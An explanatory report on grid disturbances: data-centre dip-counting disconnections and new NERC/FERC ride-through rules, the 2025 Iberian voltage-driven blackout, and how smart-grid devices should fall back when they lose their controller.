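Data centres use uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) to keep computers running when the voltage dips. A typical UPS switches the computers to batteries, then back to the grid once the voltage recovers. The batteries cover brief disturbances or power the computers until a backup generator starts. Some sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and staff usually have to switch these systems back to the grid by hand.

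Many of the data centres also counted the dips. If they detected a set number, typically three in one minute, they switched to backup power and stayed on it until staff reconnected them manually. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid for hours. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand in total during the event, none of it because the utility disconnected customers.

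*Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), calls this logic "3 strikes you're out". It makes sense for a single building, because repeated dips may mean that the supply is about to fail, and the building's batteries will not last long. But the line's equipment was also following a sensible procedure, and each time it tried to restore power, it caused another dip that counted towards the data centres' limit for disconnecting.

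Spacing the attempts so that successive dips are more than 30 seconds apart could prevent this, because a data centre with the typical setting would then never count three in a minute. However, the line would stay off for longer after faults that clear quickly. NERC's review advises utilities to consider the possible loss of data-centre demand when they set their reclosing times, but they can do that well only if they know how each data centre counts dips.

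The grid was in little danger in 2024. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal because less power was flowing through the lines, so operators switched off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. The loss of a similar amount of power had a small effect partly because the eastern grid is far larger than the invented 30 GW system.

Reconnection could have caused a second disturbance. If 1,260 MW of demand returned at once, the frequency of the invented system would start to fall at about 0.3 Hz per second. If the data centres returned at a combined 50 MW a minute, reconnection would take about 25 minutes, but power stations could keep up with the increase. NERC reported no significant trouble with reconnection in 2024, and recommended that utilities agree reconnection rates with large customers in advance.

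A much larger disturbance followed on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure disconnected a line in Northern Virginia, and PJM reports that data centres using 2,970 MW moved to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. Operators brought supply and demand back within permitted limits in nine minutes, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. Because the first group's disconnection helped trigger the second group's, counting only the sites that respond to the original fault can underestimate the total loss of demand.

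### Staying connected within limits

In both states, the equipment did what its settings required, and the rest of the grid had to correct the resulting imbalance. A solar plant that stops for five minutes loses a little income but avoids a risk to its electronics. The choice looks even simpler for a data centre. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer giving his own views, wrote that "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything".

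The earlier cost formula shows how this leads to early disconnection. Suppose, in invented units, that switching to backup power costs a data centre 1 whether or not the supply then fails, while staying connected through a real failure costs it 1,000. It should disconnect whenever the probability of failure is above 0.1%. If disconnecting also costs everyone else 99, the threshold should be 10%. The owner has no reason to use the higher threshold unless a rule or contract requires it. The 99 is also hard to estimate, because a data centre that disconnects when no others do may hardly disturb the grid.

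Ride-through rules replace the owner's threshold with a common one. They define an envelope, which is a set of limits on voltage or frequency and on how long each departure from normal may last. Equipment has to stay connected inside the envelope and may disconnect outside it. For example, this was the low-frequency part of PRC-024-2 for the western grid in 2016:

| Frequency | How long it must last before a generator may trip |
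|---|---:|
| Above 59.4 Hz | The generator must stay connected |
| Above 58.4 and up to 59.4 Hz | 180 seconds |
| Above 57.8 and up to 58.4 Hz | 30 seconds |
| Above 57.3 and up to 57.8 Hz | 7.5 seconds |
| Above 57.0 and up to 57.3 Hz | 0.75 seconds |
| 57.0 Hz or below | No minimum |

The grid's actual frequency fell no lower than 59.867 Hz during the Blue Cut event, so it stayed within the top row. The envelope was adequate, but the inverters applied it to a false measurement. A ride-through rule therefore also has to specify how equipment measures frequency, or require a delay before disconnection that is long enough for measurement errors to pass.

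Voltage envelopes work the same way. A hypothetical rule might require data centres to stay connected if the voltage falls to 25% of normal for up to 150 milliseconds. Each dip in July 2024 was within those limits, but the sites that disconnected at the third dip did so because of the number of dips, so a rule that applied to each dip separately would not have kept them connected. The rule would also need to specify how many dips in a row the equipment must tolerate.

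"Staying connected" also needs a definition. Some inverter manufacturers described a pause in output as ride-through because the inverter remained electrically connected, but NERC distinguished sharply between the two. Until it resumes supplying current, a connected inverter is little better for the grid than a disconnected one.

The rules for solar plants have moved towards requiring ride-through. A 2014 amendment to IEEE 1547, the standard for small generators, allowed them to ride through disturbances, and the 2018 revision required them to. IEEE 2800, published in 2022, covers large plants that connect to the transmission grid through inverters. NERC has since written PRC-029, which sets requirements for how such plants perform when riding through disturbances, whereas PRC-024-2 covered only their protection settings.

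This took years, and more plants stopped in the meantime. NERC issued an alert about inverter settings after its 2017 report, according to ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*. But NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) describes another loss during a fire in October 2017, and its *April and May 2018 Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbances Report* describes two more.

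### New rules for large electricity users

Data centres had no equivalent duty to ride through disturbances, because NERC's standards apply mainly to the companies that plan and run the grid. *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the standards have generally left those companies to plan around demand. Federal law also covers users of the main grid, but regulators may not have considered applying the standards directly to a class of customers before.

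NERC started by setting up a task force on large loads in August 2024, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). It then published the Virginia review and a report on the risks. In September 2025 it sent grid companies a Level 2 alert, which recommended practices and asked how well prepared they were. Their answers showed poor preparation. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that grid models could not predict how 77% of the data-centre demand that NERC evaluated, or about 25,500 MW, would behave during a disturbance.

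On 4 May 2026 NERC issued an alert at Level 3, its highest. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) asks grid companies to take seven actions. They include collecting data centres' protection settings, studying what happens if many sites disconnect at once, and installing recorders that capture each site's response to a fault. The alert also asks grid companies to test new sites, where possible, by raising and lowering the voltage by 10% while the computers are running, and to work with customers to improve ride-through as far as the equipment allows. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to act, and the alert did not bind data centres.

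The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, made the process compulsory on 16 July 2026. National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026) reports that NERC had until 31 December to submit standards for "computational loads" and rules for registering their owners, and until 1 March 2027 to submit a plan for further standards. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the order meant that NERC's own schedule was "not optional", according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*.

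The draft standards had passed their final industry ballot by October (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They would apply to computational loads of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. In November, NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But PJM had said in August that the first set of standards would not include minimum ride-through requirements, which it expected in 2027. Data centres may therefore come under mandatory federal standards before any of those standards requires them to stay connected through a brief dip.

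Texas moved faster, and its ride-through requirements for large loads took effect on 1 August 2026. Its grid is separate from the eastern one and much smaller, so the sudden loss of a given amount of demand changes its frequency more quickly. Cooper (2026) wrote in November, in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, that the first sites built to the Texas standard were about to open, and argued that firm rules need not slow development. Cooper runs ON.energy, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Sites that have not yet opened also cannot show how well the standard works during a fault.

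### The owners' objection

Owners object that staying connected can damage equipment or interrupt computing, and that they would bear the loss. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN that NERC's guidance should reflect the technical limits of data-centre equipment and not single out one industry. Savalia supports ride-through but accepts that it lets disturbances reach further into a building than current designs allow. Some sites need only new settings, while others depend on suppliers' software that was not built for this kind of adjustment, or need design changes that take years. Some existing equipment cannot ride through disturbances at all.

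Solar owners had a similar problem. One manufacturer told NERC that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. Other inverters came from companies that no longer existed, so nobody could easily write and test new software for them. If a replacement inverter needed a different input voltage, the owner might have to rearrange the panels.

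The objection is strong for old equipment but weaker for new designs. An envelope allows a machine to disconnect once a disturbance is deep or long enough, so the machine does not have to stay connected until it breaks. Designers who know the envelope beforehand can choose equipment that withstands the disturbances within it.

A data centre can also protect its computers and still return to the grid quickly. A battery can power the computers through a 66-millisecond dip until the voltage recovers, so it was the counting rule that kept data centres on backup power for hours in 2024. If thousands of megawatts switch to batteries together, the grid still suddenly loses that load, even if only for a second or two. But the load returns before operators have to reduce generation to match, and owners can keep their protection against a real power cut.

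Owners also have reasons to cooperate. If many sites disconnect at once and cause a wider failure, they all lose their normal supply. Good documentation may also make it easier to connect a site to the grid. Savalia notes that if a site's settings are in doubt, Texas planners assume that it will disconnect when the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it will not reconnect during the simulated event. An owner who documents better performance can have the site modelled as it really is.

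Savalia also asks utilities to publish how and when their lines reclose after a fault, because data-centre engineers cannot set a dip counter to match a reclosing sequence they don't know.

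## A protective cascade: the Iberian blackout, 2025

In California and Virginia, the rest of the grid made up for the equipment that had disconnected, but in Spain on 28 April 2025 it could not. Protective equipment disconnected generators to shield them from high voltage, which pushed the voltage higher, and shortly after 12:33 p.m. all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The protective equipment followed fixed thresholds, and no learned model controlled it.

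ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel produced a factual report in October 2025 and a final report on the causes in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises its work. The panel's leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect. Its members included Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish transmission grid, and the Spanish regulator.

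### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives a current. Spain's largest lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Frequency is normally almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so operators have to control it locally.

They do this mainly with reactive power. In an alternating-current system, coils (such as those in motors) and capacitors store a little energy and return it in every cycle, delivering none overall. By convention, capacitors produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and coils absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Reactive power is measured in megavars (Mvar).

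A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. In *Iberian blackout*, a set of lecture slides, Bialek (2026) explains that a line's production depends on the square of its voltage and so hardly changes, while its absorption grows with the square of the current. If a line produces 100 Mvar and absorbs 100 Mvar at full current, then at half the current it still produces 100 Mvar but absorbs only 25. The remaining 75 Mvar pushes up the voltage. Lightly loaded lines therefore tend to have high voltages.

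Conventional power stations can adjust their reactive power continuously as the voltage changes. Most Spanish wind and solar plants instead absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. If a plant absorbs 20 Mvar for every 100 MW it generates, cutting its output by 100 MW also cuts its absorption by 20 Mvar, even if the voltage is already too high. The lines that carried the plant's power also absorb less, which raises the voltage further.

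### The countermeasures

At 12:03 p.m. power on the Iberian grid began to swing about 0.6 times a second, and it did so for about five minutes. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) suggests that the swings came from a faulty control system at a solar plant in the province of Badajoz. The panel traced them to unstable power electronics in southern Spain, according to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). At 12:19 a slower swing, of a kind familiar on the European grid, began between Iberia and eastern Europe and lasted three minutes.

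Such oscillations can break a grid apart if they grow, so the Spanish and French operators had a plan for them. They reconnected lines and reduced Spain's exports. They also switched a direct-current link with France to a mode that sent a constant 1,000 MW out of Spain. The oscillations died down both times.

But several of these steps raised the voltage. With more lines in service and less power to export, each line carried less current. Most of the export cuts came from solar plants in the south, which had made the cheapest offers to reduce output, and those plants absorbed less reactive power as a result. The oscillations had pulled the voltage down to about 375 kV in places, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

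Each step made sense when the operators took it, because the voltage was low and the oscillations were the more urgent danger. However, these steps had used up the margin for handling high voltage. From 12:22 voltages rose across the country. Operators started to reconnect the reactors, but they had to decide on each one and switch it by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, according to the press-briefing slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Red Eléctrica had also asked a gas-fired power station in the south to help control the voltage, but the station needed an hour and a half to start.

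### Ninety seconds

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants start to cut output, by about 500 MW in under a minute |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
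| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The Granada transformer shows how one disconnection affected the rest. The plants behind it had been absorbing 165 Mvar. After it disconnected, the voltage at its connection to the 400 kV grid rose from below 418 kV to 424 kV.

Both figures were within Spain's limits. Red Eléctrica infers that the voltage was too high only on the plant's side of the transformer. These transformers have adjustable ratios, and the plant's had probably been set to compensate for the earlier low voltage. A transformer set to add 5% keeps doing so after the grid recovers, until its controls readjust. A grid voltage of 418 kV, 4.5% above nominal, then becomes almost 10% above nominal inside the plant.

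An example with invented figures shows why the disconnections spread. Suppose five plants are set to disconnect at 430, 432, 434, 436 and 438 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kV. All five are running at 428 kV when a small disturbance raises the voltage to 430 kV. The first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 433 kV and causes the second to disconnect. The voltage is now 436 kV, so the third and fourth plants disconnect, followed by the fifth. If all five had been set to stay connected up to 440 kV, the same disturbance would not have disconnected any of them.

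Spain's rules allowed up to 435 kV on the 400 kV grid, while most of Europe kept to 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left little or no margin between the highest permitted voltage and the point at which they could disconnect. The panel found that some generators had lower settings or disconnected without delay. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose, and grid operators could neither see nor control them.

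The cascade was too fast for its overvoltage to count as a violation on the official incident scale, which requires an overvoltage to last more than 30 seconds. Spanish voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of the final report.

UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) includes the panel's conclusion that Iberia would have fallen out of step "even with significantly higher inertia values". The panel thus disagreed with early commentary, which often blamed too little inertia in the grid's rotating machines.

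### What load shedding did

By 12:33:19 Iberia had lost more than 2.5 GW of generation and its frequency was falling from the normal European value of 50 Hz. Automatic load shedding is the standard defence. Relays, which are automatic switches, measure the frequency and disconnect customers in stages, beginning with those who will suffer least, until demand matches supply again. Red Eléctrica describes the Spanish stages that day:

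| Frequency | What the relays disconnected | Approximate demand |
|---|---|---:|
| 49.5 Hz | Pumps that store energy by moving water uphill | 2,000 MW |
| 49.3 Hz | More of these pumps | 588 MW |
| 49.0 Hz and below | Industrial customers on the transmission grid | 1,402 MW |
| 49.0 Hz and below | Homes and businesses on local networks, in steps | Varies with the step |

Portugal also disconnected pumps and industrial customers before the collapse. EU Regulation 2017/2196 requires power cuts to ordinary customers in both countries to start when frequency falls to 49 Hz and to reach about 45% of national demand by 48 Hz, in at least six steps.

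The panel found that both countries' schemes worked as designed. They might have saved the grid in a normal shortage, but here cutting demand also raised the voltage, because many customers' machines absorb reactive power and the lines serving them now carried less current. Red Eléctrica reports that this spread the voltage problem from the south into the northern half of the country. More generators then disconnected, so the frequency kept falling and the relays cut more customers.

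The load shedding also had to make up for other automatic responses. The direct-current link was still sending 1,000 MW to France because the operators had fixed its output to calm the oscillations. This export cancelled about half the benefit of switching off the first group of pumps. A gas-fired power station near Valencia disconnected when the frequency reached 49.5 Hz, although the voltage there was only 419.6 kV.

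Load shedding probably made the collapse worse, but it did not start it. The cascade was well under way before any load-shedding relay acted, and Iberia was already falling out of step with Europe. Disconnected customers stopped absorbing reactive power, but the panel's diagram of causes shows this only as a further loss near the end. The panel mainly criticises the defences for responding to frequency when the danger came from voltage. Leaving every customer connected would not have solved the problem, since the remaining generators could not have supplied them all.

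pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reports that the panel recommended adaptive load shedding, which takes current conditions into account. Suppose two neighbourhoods each use 50 MW, but one has rooftop panels producing 60 MW. It is sending 10 MW to the grid, so cutting it off makes the shortage worse. An adaptive scheme would measure the flow and cut the other neighbourhood. It could also take account of reactive power, and switch in a reactor when it disconnects a customer whose machines had been absorbing it.

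### Splitting the grid and restarting it

When generators in one region slow down relative to those in another, the power flow between them starts to surge and can damage equipment, so protective devices disconnect the lines. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected for this reason. The link to Morocco had already disconnected because the frequency was too low. The separation kept the French and Moroccan grids running, apart from a small area of southern France. But Spain had been importing up to 4,609 MW over the French lines, more than the pumps and industrial customers had freed up.

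Some operators also split their own grids deliberately to save part of them. This works only if each part has roughly enough generation for its own customers. An area with 5 GW of supply and 6 GW of demand has to cut 1 GW of demand almost immediately. Red Eléctrica argues that its protection could not have isolated the trouble within Iberia, because the grid has many interconnected routes and nobody could have known in advance which substations the high voltage would affect or how much supply and demand each part would have left.

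After a total blackout, most power stations cannot restart alone because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity. The restart, called a black start, has to begin with plants that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric ones with batteries or a diesel generator. Nuclear plants also need power to cool their reactors after shutdown, and Spain's nuclear safety regulator later reviewed how the country's plants had performed without an outside supply (CSN, 2026).

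The hydro plant first energises a line to another power station. Operators connect some customers to give the generators a steady load, start the second station, and add more customers as output grows. Once two areas restored this way have matching frequencies and voltages, operators can join them.

This is delicate work. Connecting a town that uses 20 MW to an area generating 200 MW raises the area's demand by 10%, equivalent to adding 3 GW on a 30 GW grid. The lines are also lightly loaded at first, so high voltage is a problem again. Attempts in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other regions failed, so operators had to energise those regions from neighbouring ones.

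France and Morocco were able to supply power because their lines had disconnected in time. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that eight black-start areas were running in Spain by 3:30 p.m. Portugal reconnected to the European grid at 6:36 p.m., and its transmission grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. Spain's followed at about 4 a.m. By 7 a.m. Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of demand, according to Enginyers Industrials de Catalunya (2025), an engineers' association. Phone failures at some local network companies and power stations slowed the restoration.

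### The cost of switching everything off

More than 50 million people lost electricity. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the blackout paralysed cities and stranded passengers on trains. News reports linked several deaths to it, including those of three family members in Galicia killed by generator fumes. CEOE, Spain's main employers' association, made an early estimate that the blackout had cost the economy about €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual output.

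Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW. If supply returned at a steady rate over 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, customers went without about 240 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Cutting off 4,000 MW for an hour, roughly the load of the pumps and industrial customers in the Spanish scheme, would withhold 4 gigawatt-hours, one-sixtieth as much.

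By this measure, load shedding is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of a total blackout by more than about 1.7 percentage points. The real threshold is probably lower, because stopping a pump for an hour does little harm, while a national blackout also stops trains, phones and water pumps. The failure in April 2025 is therefore a reason to improve load shedding rather than abandon it.

### The dispute over voltage control

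Red Eléctrica blames the generating companies. Operating Procedure 7.4 requires large conventional power stations to adjust their reactive power to control the voltage, and Red Eléctrica says several did not absorb as much as they should have. In its simulation, Spain stays connected to France if those stations comply. The operator also lists solar and wind plants that disconnected even though the voltage at their grid connection was within the permitted range.

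The generating companies reply that Red Eléctrica chose to run the grid with too little protection. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) quotes their association, Aelec, as saying that Spain's synchronous generation, which comes from the rotating machines in conventional power stations, was at its lowest level of the year that day. Aelec also says Red Eléctrica had failed to correct a weakness in voltage control despite many earlier warnings. Bialek counts only ten conventional plants providing continuous voltage control, few of them in the south, where the trouble began.

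Industry associations defended renewable generators by saying that Spanish rules had not allowed their plants to control voltage (Strategic Energy, 2025). EPRI (2025), a US research institute, notes that Spain had required plants to have this capability for many years but had not used it. Red Eléctrica says it had proposed new rules and was still waiting for approval.

The panel supports parts of each case. Some conventional generators did break the rule requiring them to match their reactive power target at least 75% of the time. But the rule did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and it set no penalty for breaking it. Operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what they were getting.

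The evidence on early disconnections is less complete than Red Eléctrica's list suggests. Red Eléctrica judged the voltage near one Badajoz substation to be within limits, but had no high-resolution measurements from the substation itself. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the panel's factual report gave a voltage of 435.4 kV at the moment of the disconnection, which the loss of generation may already have affected. At that stage the panel did not know why the plants had disconnected. Other owners had no fault records to provide.

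Red Eléctrica's simulation is strong evidence that compliance would have helped, but it does not show whether the operator should have relied on compliance. The panel's own simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. That reserve could have come from compliant power stations, additional power stations, renewable plants or faster reactors. If an operator depends on ten plants and cannot check their response in real time, it needs a margin in case some fall short.

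The panel's job did not include assigning legal responsibility, and both sides have claimed support from the investigations. Red Eléctrica (2026) said the final report confirmed its analysis. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of the largest generating companies, paid for EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which states that it does not assign blame. In April 2026 Spain's markets regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies for alleged "serious" ones.

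### Recommendations and progress

The panel made 22 recommendations. Besides adaptive load shedding, they include:

- keeping the 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV throughout Europe, which would leave more room before generators disconnect;
- having renewable plants respond to the voltage instead of keeping a fixed ratio;
- checking protection settings and requiring equipment, especially small solar systems, to tolerate higher voltages;
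- improving restoration plans and the records available to investigators.

Higher tolerances have a limit, because excessive voltage can destroy equipment. At one substation it passed 480 kV a second before the collapse.

Most of the progress so far concerns renewable plants. The CNMC updated Operating Procedure 7.4 in June 2025 to let them control voltage. *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026) reports that Red Eléctrica had approved 15 GW of renewable plants for this by the end of October 2026, out of a possible 32.5 GW, with about 5 GW added in the previous three months. The operator was also using gas-fired power stations less to keep the grid within its limits.

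The service can reduce a plant's income, because an inverter's capacity limits its combined active and reactive power. An inverter rated at 100 megavolt-amperes can supply 98 MW while it absorbs 20 Mvar, but only 80 MW while it absorbs 60 Mvar, since √(80² + 60²) = 100. On a sunny afternoon the owner may have to give up sales to help limit the voltage, so payment or penalties will affect how well the arrangement works.

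Changes to the emergency defences are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, a Spanish decree ordered Red Eléctrica to review several aspects of grid operation, including the response to rapid voltage changes. CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) covers load shedding and restoration, but its proposals are advisory.

In October 2026 the CNMC criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination and called for closer control of the power stations needed for a restart. It also warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). A full test would mean deliberately blacking out part of the country. Operators can rehearse parts of the process while the rest of the grid keeps running, for example by having a hydro plant start without outside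 power and energise a spare line to the next power station.

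## When a smart grid loses its controller: the open question

In Spain, operators could still send instructions, but the cascade was too fast for them to stop. A smart grid can also lose its instructions while its equipment still works. Its software adjusts many generators, batteries and loads over communication links. For example, it can set how much a rooftop solar system exports, when a battery charges and when a car charger waits. Every device therefore needs a fallback for when the instructions stop.

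Devices also need a fallback when the controller is still running but its operators no longer trust it, perhaps because conditions differ from those a learned model was trained on. This case is harder for a device to detect. A battery can use a timer to detect that no message has arrived for ten minutes, but an order to discharge at full power looks the same whether the controller is right or wrong. Someone who can see more of the grid has to tell the devices to stop following the controller.

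The table shows what each of the five main responses would mean if 100,000 homes, each exporting 5 kilowatts (kW) of solar power, lost their controller at the same moment.

| Response | Total export afterwards |
|---|---|
| Hold the last instruction | 500 MW, for as long as the sun shines |
| Return to a default limit of 1.5 kW | 150 MW |
| Follow local voltage and frequency | Up to 500 MW, and less where either is too high |
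| Hand over to human operators | Whatever they can still arrange |
| Disconnect | 0 MW |

### Carrying on with the last instruction

The simplest response is to carry on, as Polish wind and solar farms did during a cyberattack on 29 December 2025. CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, describes the attack in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The attack targeted at least 30 farms during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures. Each farm connects to the grid through a substation, usually unstaffed, where a device called a remote terminal unit reports to the local grid company and passes on its commands.

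The attackers logged in to these units with default passwords. At most of the farms they installed corrupted software that made the unit crash and restart endlessly. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating and the national grid stayed stable. Wind turbines and solar inverters have their own controls, so they can run without constant instructions.

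This is encouraging, but the farms were too small to test the grid. CERT Polska reports that losing all 30 would not have made it unstable at the time. If a nearby line had become overloaded, the grid company could not have reduced a farm's output remotely. In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays, which detect short circuits and isolate them. A farm can run for hours without instructions, but running without working protection is much more dangerous, and a grid company that has lost contact may not be able to tell which is happening.

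The usual objection to carrying on is that conditions change. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the country's main power grids, warns in its *Communication System Failure Guidelines* (2020) that a power plant acting on old information can work against the grid's current needs. Suppose a solar plant is absorbing reactive power because the voltage is high. If the voltage then falls but the plant gets no update, it will keep pulling the voltage down. Spain's direct-current link to France caused a similar problem when it kept exporting 1,000 MW during the collapse.

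AEMO therefore allows large plants to hold old values only briefly. If a generating unit loses its own measurements, it may freeze the last ones it received. If the loss lasts longer than 30 seconds or happens again within an hour, the unit has to reduce its output to zero and shut down. A unit that cannot freeze its values must shut down immediately.

Small devices can keep following instructions for longer after losing contact if they store a schedule. Many Australian solar systems use a communications standard called CSIP-AUS. BSGIP's *CSIP AUS v1.2 explainer* (2025), from a research programme at the Australian National University, states that each device must be able to store at least 24 scheduled instructions. A device that loses contact completes its stored instructions before doing anything else. Twenty-four quarter-hour instructions last six hours, and 24 hourly ones last a day. A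 longer schedule covers a longer loss of contact, but it also relies on an older forecast.

### Returning to a default setting

When the schedule runs out, the device returns to its default setting. South Australia's flexible solar exports show how engineers choose that default. On a sunny day, rooftop systems in the same street export at about the same time, which can overload the local transformer or push the voltage too high. SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023), a trial report by the state's local grid company, estimates that the existing network can take an average of 1.5 kW per customer if every limit is fixed. Most of the time, the network can take much more.

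The company began offering some customers a flexible limit in 2021. Every 15 minutes, its software estimates how much electricity each connection is producing and using, and adds up the results for each of more than 75,000 transformers. It then divides the spare capacity equally among the flexible customers on each transformer. The software uses conventional calculations and simplified models of typical streets, not a learned controller. In the trial, the limit varied between 1.5 and 10 kW per phase (a home has one or three phases, which are separate supply circuits). On average, systems could export 10 kW or their full capacity 99.4% of the time.

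A system that loses its connection falls back to 1.5 kW. *Dynamic Exports* (2023), a fact sheet from the state's Department for Energy and Mining, confirms the figure and says the system returns to its flexible limit automatically once it receives a valid one. The fallback may have dropped in some areas since then. SA Power Networks' *For Solar Retailers and Installers* now gives a fixed limit of 0 to 1.5 kW per phase, depending on the area, and a flexible range that starts at either 0 or 1.5 kW.

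Dropping to 1.5 kW costs a single home little. If a system would otherwise have exported 5 kW for four hours, the owner loses the income from 14 kilowatt-hours. The network could have taken the full export 99.4% of the time, but a disconnected device can't detect whether it is in the other 0.6%, so the default has to be safe for the worst hour. The low default also gives owners a reason to keep their internet connection working.

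However, if 100,000 systems drop from 5 kW to 1.5 kW together, the grid loses 100,000 × 3.5 kW = 350 MW. On a hypothetical grid with a capacity of 3 GW, a frequency of 50 Hz and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the frequency would start to fall at about 0.73 Hz per second. If nothing else responded, it would reach 49 Hz in 1.4 seconds. South Australia's grid normally has connections to neighbouring states, which would supply some of the missing power. But the example shows that the state that protects a street's transformer can endanger the wider grid.

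A faulty home router affects one system, but some failures could affect thousands. SA Power Networks ran its trial software on Microsoft's cloud service, and the inverter manufacturer Fronius developed a cloud system to pass the limits on to its own devices. An outage in either could cut communication with many homes at once. If those homes had all received schedules of the same length at about the same time, the schedules would also run out at about the same time.

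BSGIP therefore warns against dropping immediately to the default. Unless the grid company sets another rate, a device changes its limit by 16.67% of its rated power per minute. A 5 kW system that starts at a 5 kW limit then moves by 0.83 kW a minute and takes 4.2 minutes to reach 1.5 kW. Across the whole fleet, this turns a sudden loss of 350 MW into a decline of about 83 MW a minute, which other power stations have a much better chance of replacing. This only works if devices follow the ramp, which equipment with only an on-off switch may not be able to do.

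BSGIP also recommends that future schedules gradually approach the default, especially towards night. If a schedule ends after sunset, solar systems lose no output when they switch to the default because they are no longer generating. But a schedule that runs from noon until after sunset depends on a forecast for the whole afternoon. If clouds arrive or customers use much less electricity than forecast, the grid company cannot send new limits to homes that have lost contact.

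Flexible export limits change routinely with local conditions, but Victoria uses CSIP-AUS for an emergency backstop. On a mild, sunny day, people use little heating or cooling, and solar systems may produce more power than the grid can safely handle. AEMO decides how much load the grid needs, and local grid companies then signal solar systems to stop exporting or generating.

The main worry with a backstop is that a device will miss the order and keep exporting. Suppose 10% of the 100,000 systems are offline when the order goes out. If each is still exporting 5 kW, operators have 50 MW that they cannot cut, compared with 15 MW if each has already fallen back to 1.5 kW. A low default therefore helps with an emergency order but makes a sudden loss of communications more disruptive. The 1.5 kW figure is South Australia's, and requirements vary between Australian states.

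The default values in IEEE 1547, the US standard for small generators, mostly set how a device responds to the voltage and frequency it measures, rather than how much it may export after losing contact.

### Following local voltage and frequency

Every device can detect from the grid's frequency whether supply exceeds demand, even if no messages are getting through. Under the usual defaults in IEEE 1547-2018, an inverter on a 60 Hz grid ignores deviations of up to 0.036 Hz. If the frequency rises further, the inverter reduces its output in proportion, at a rate that would remove its full rated power over 3 Hz.

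At 60.5 Hz, the reduction is (0.5 − 0.036) ÷ 3, or about 15% of rated power. A 5 kW inverter running at full output would cut its output by 0.77 kW, and 100,000 of them would cut 77 MW. The inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, which avoids the sudden drop of a shared default. They can also respond to high local voltage by absorbing reactive power or generating less.

Local control works less well when the frequency falls. A solar inverter already running at full output cannot supply more power. A battery can discharge, but the frequency at noon does not indicate whether the grid will need the stored energy more in the evening.

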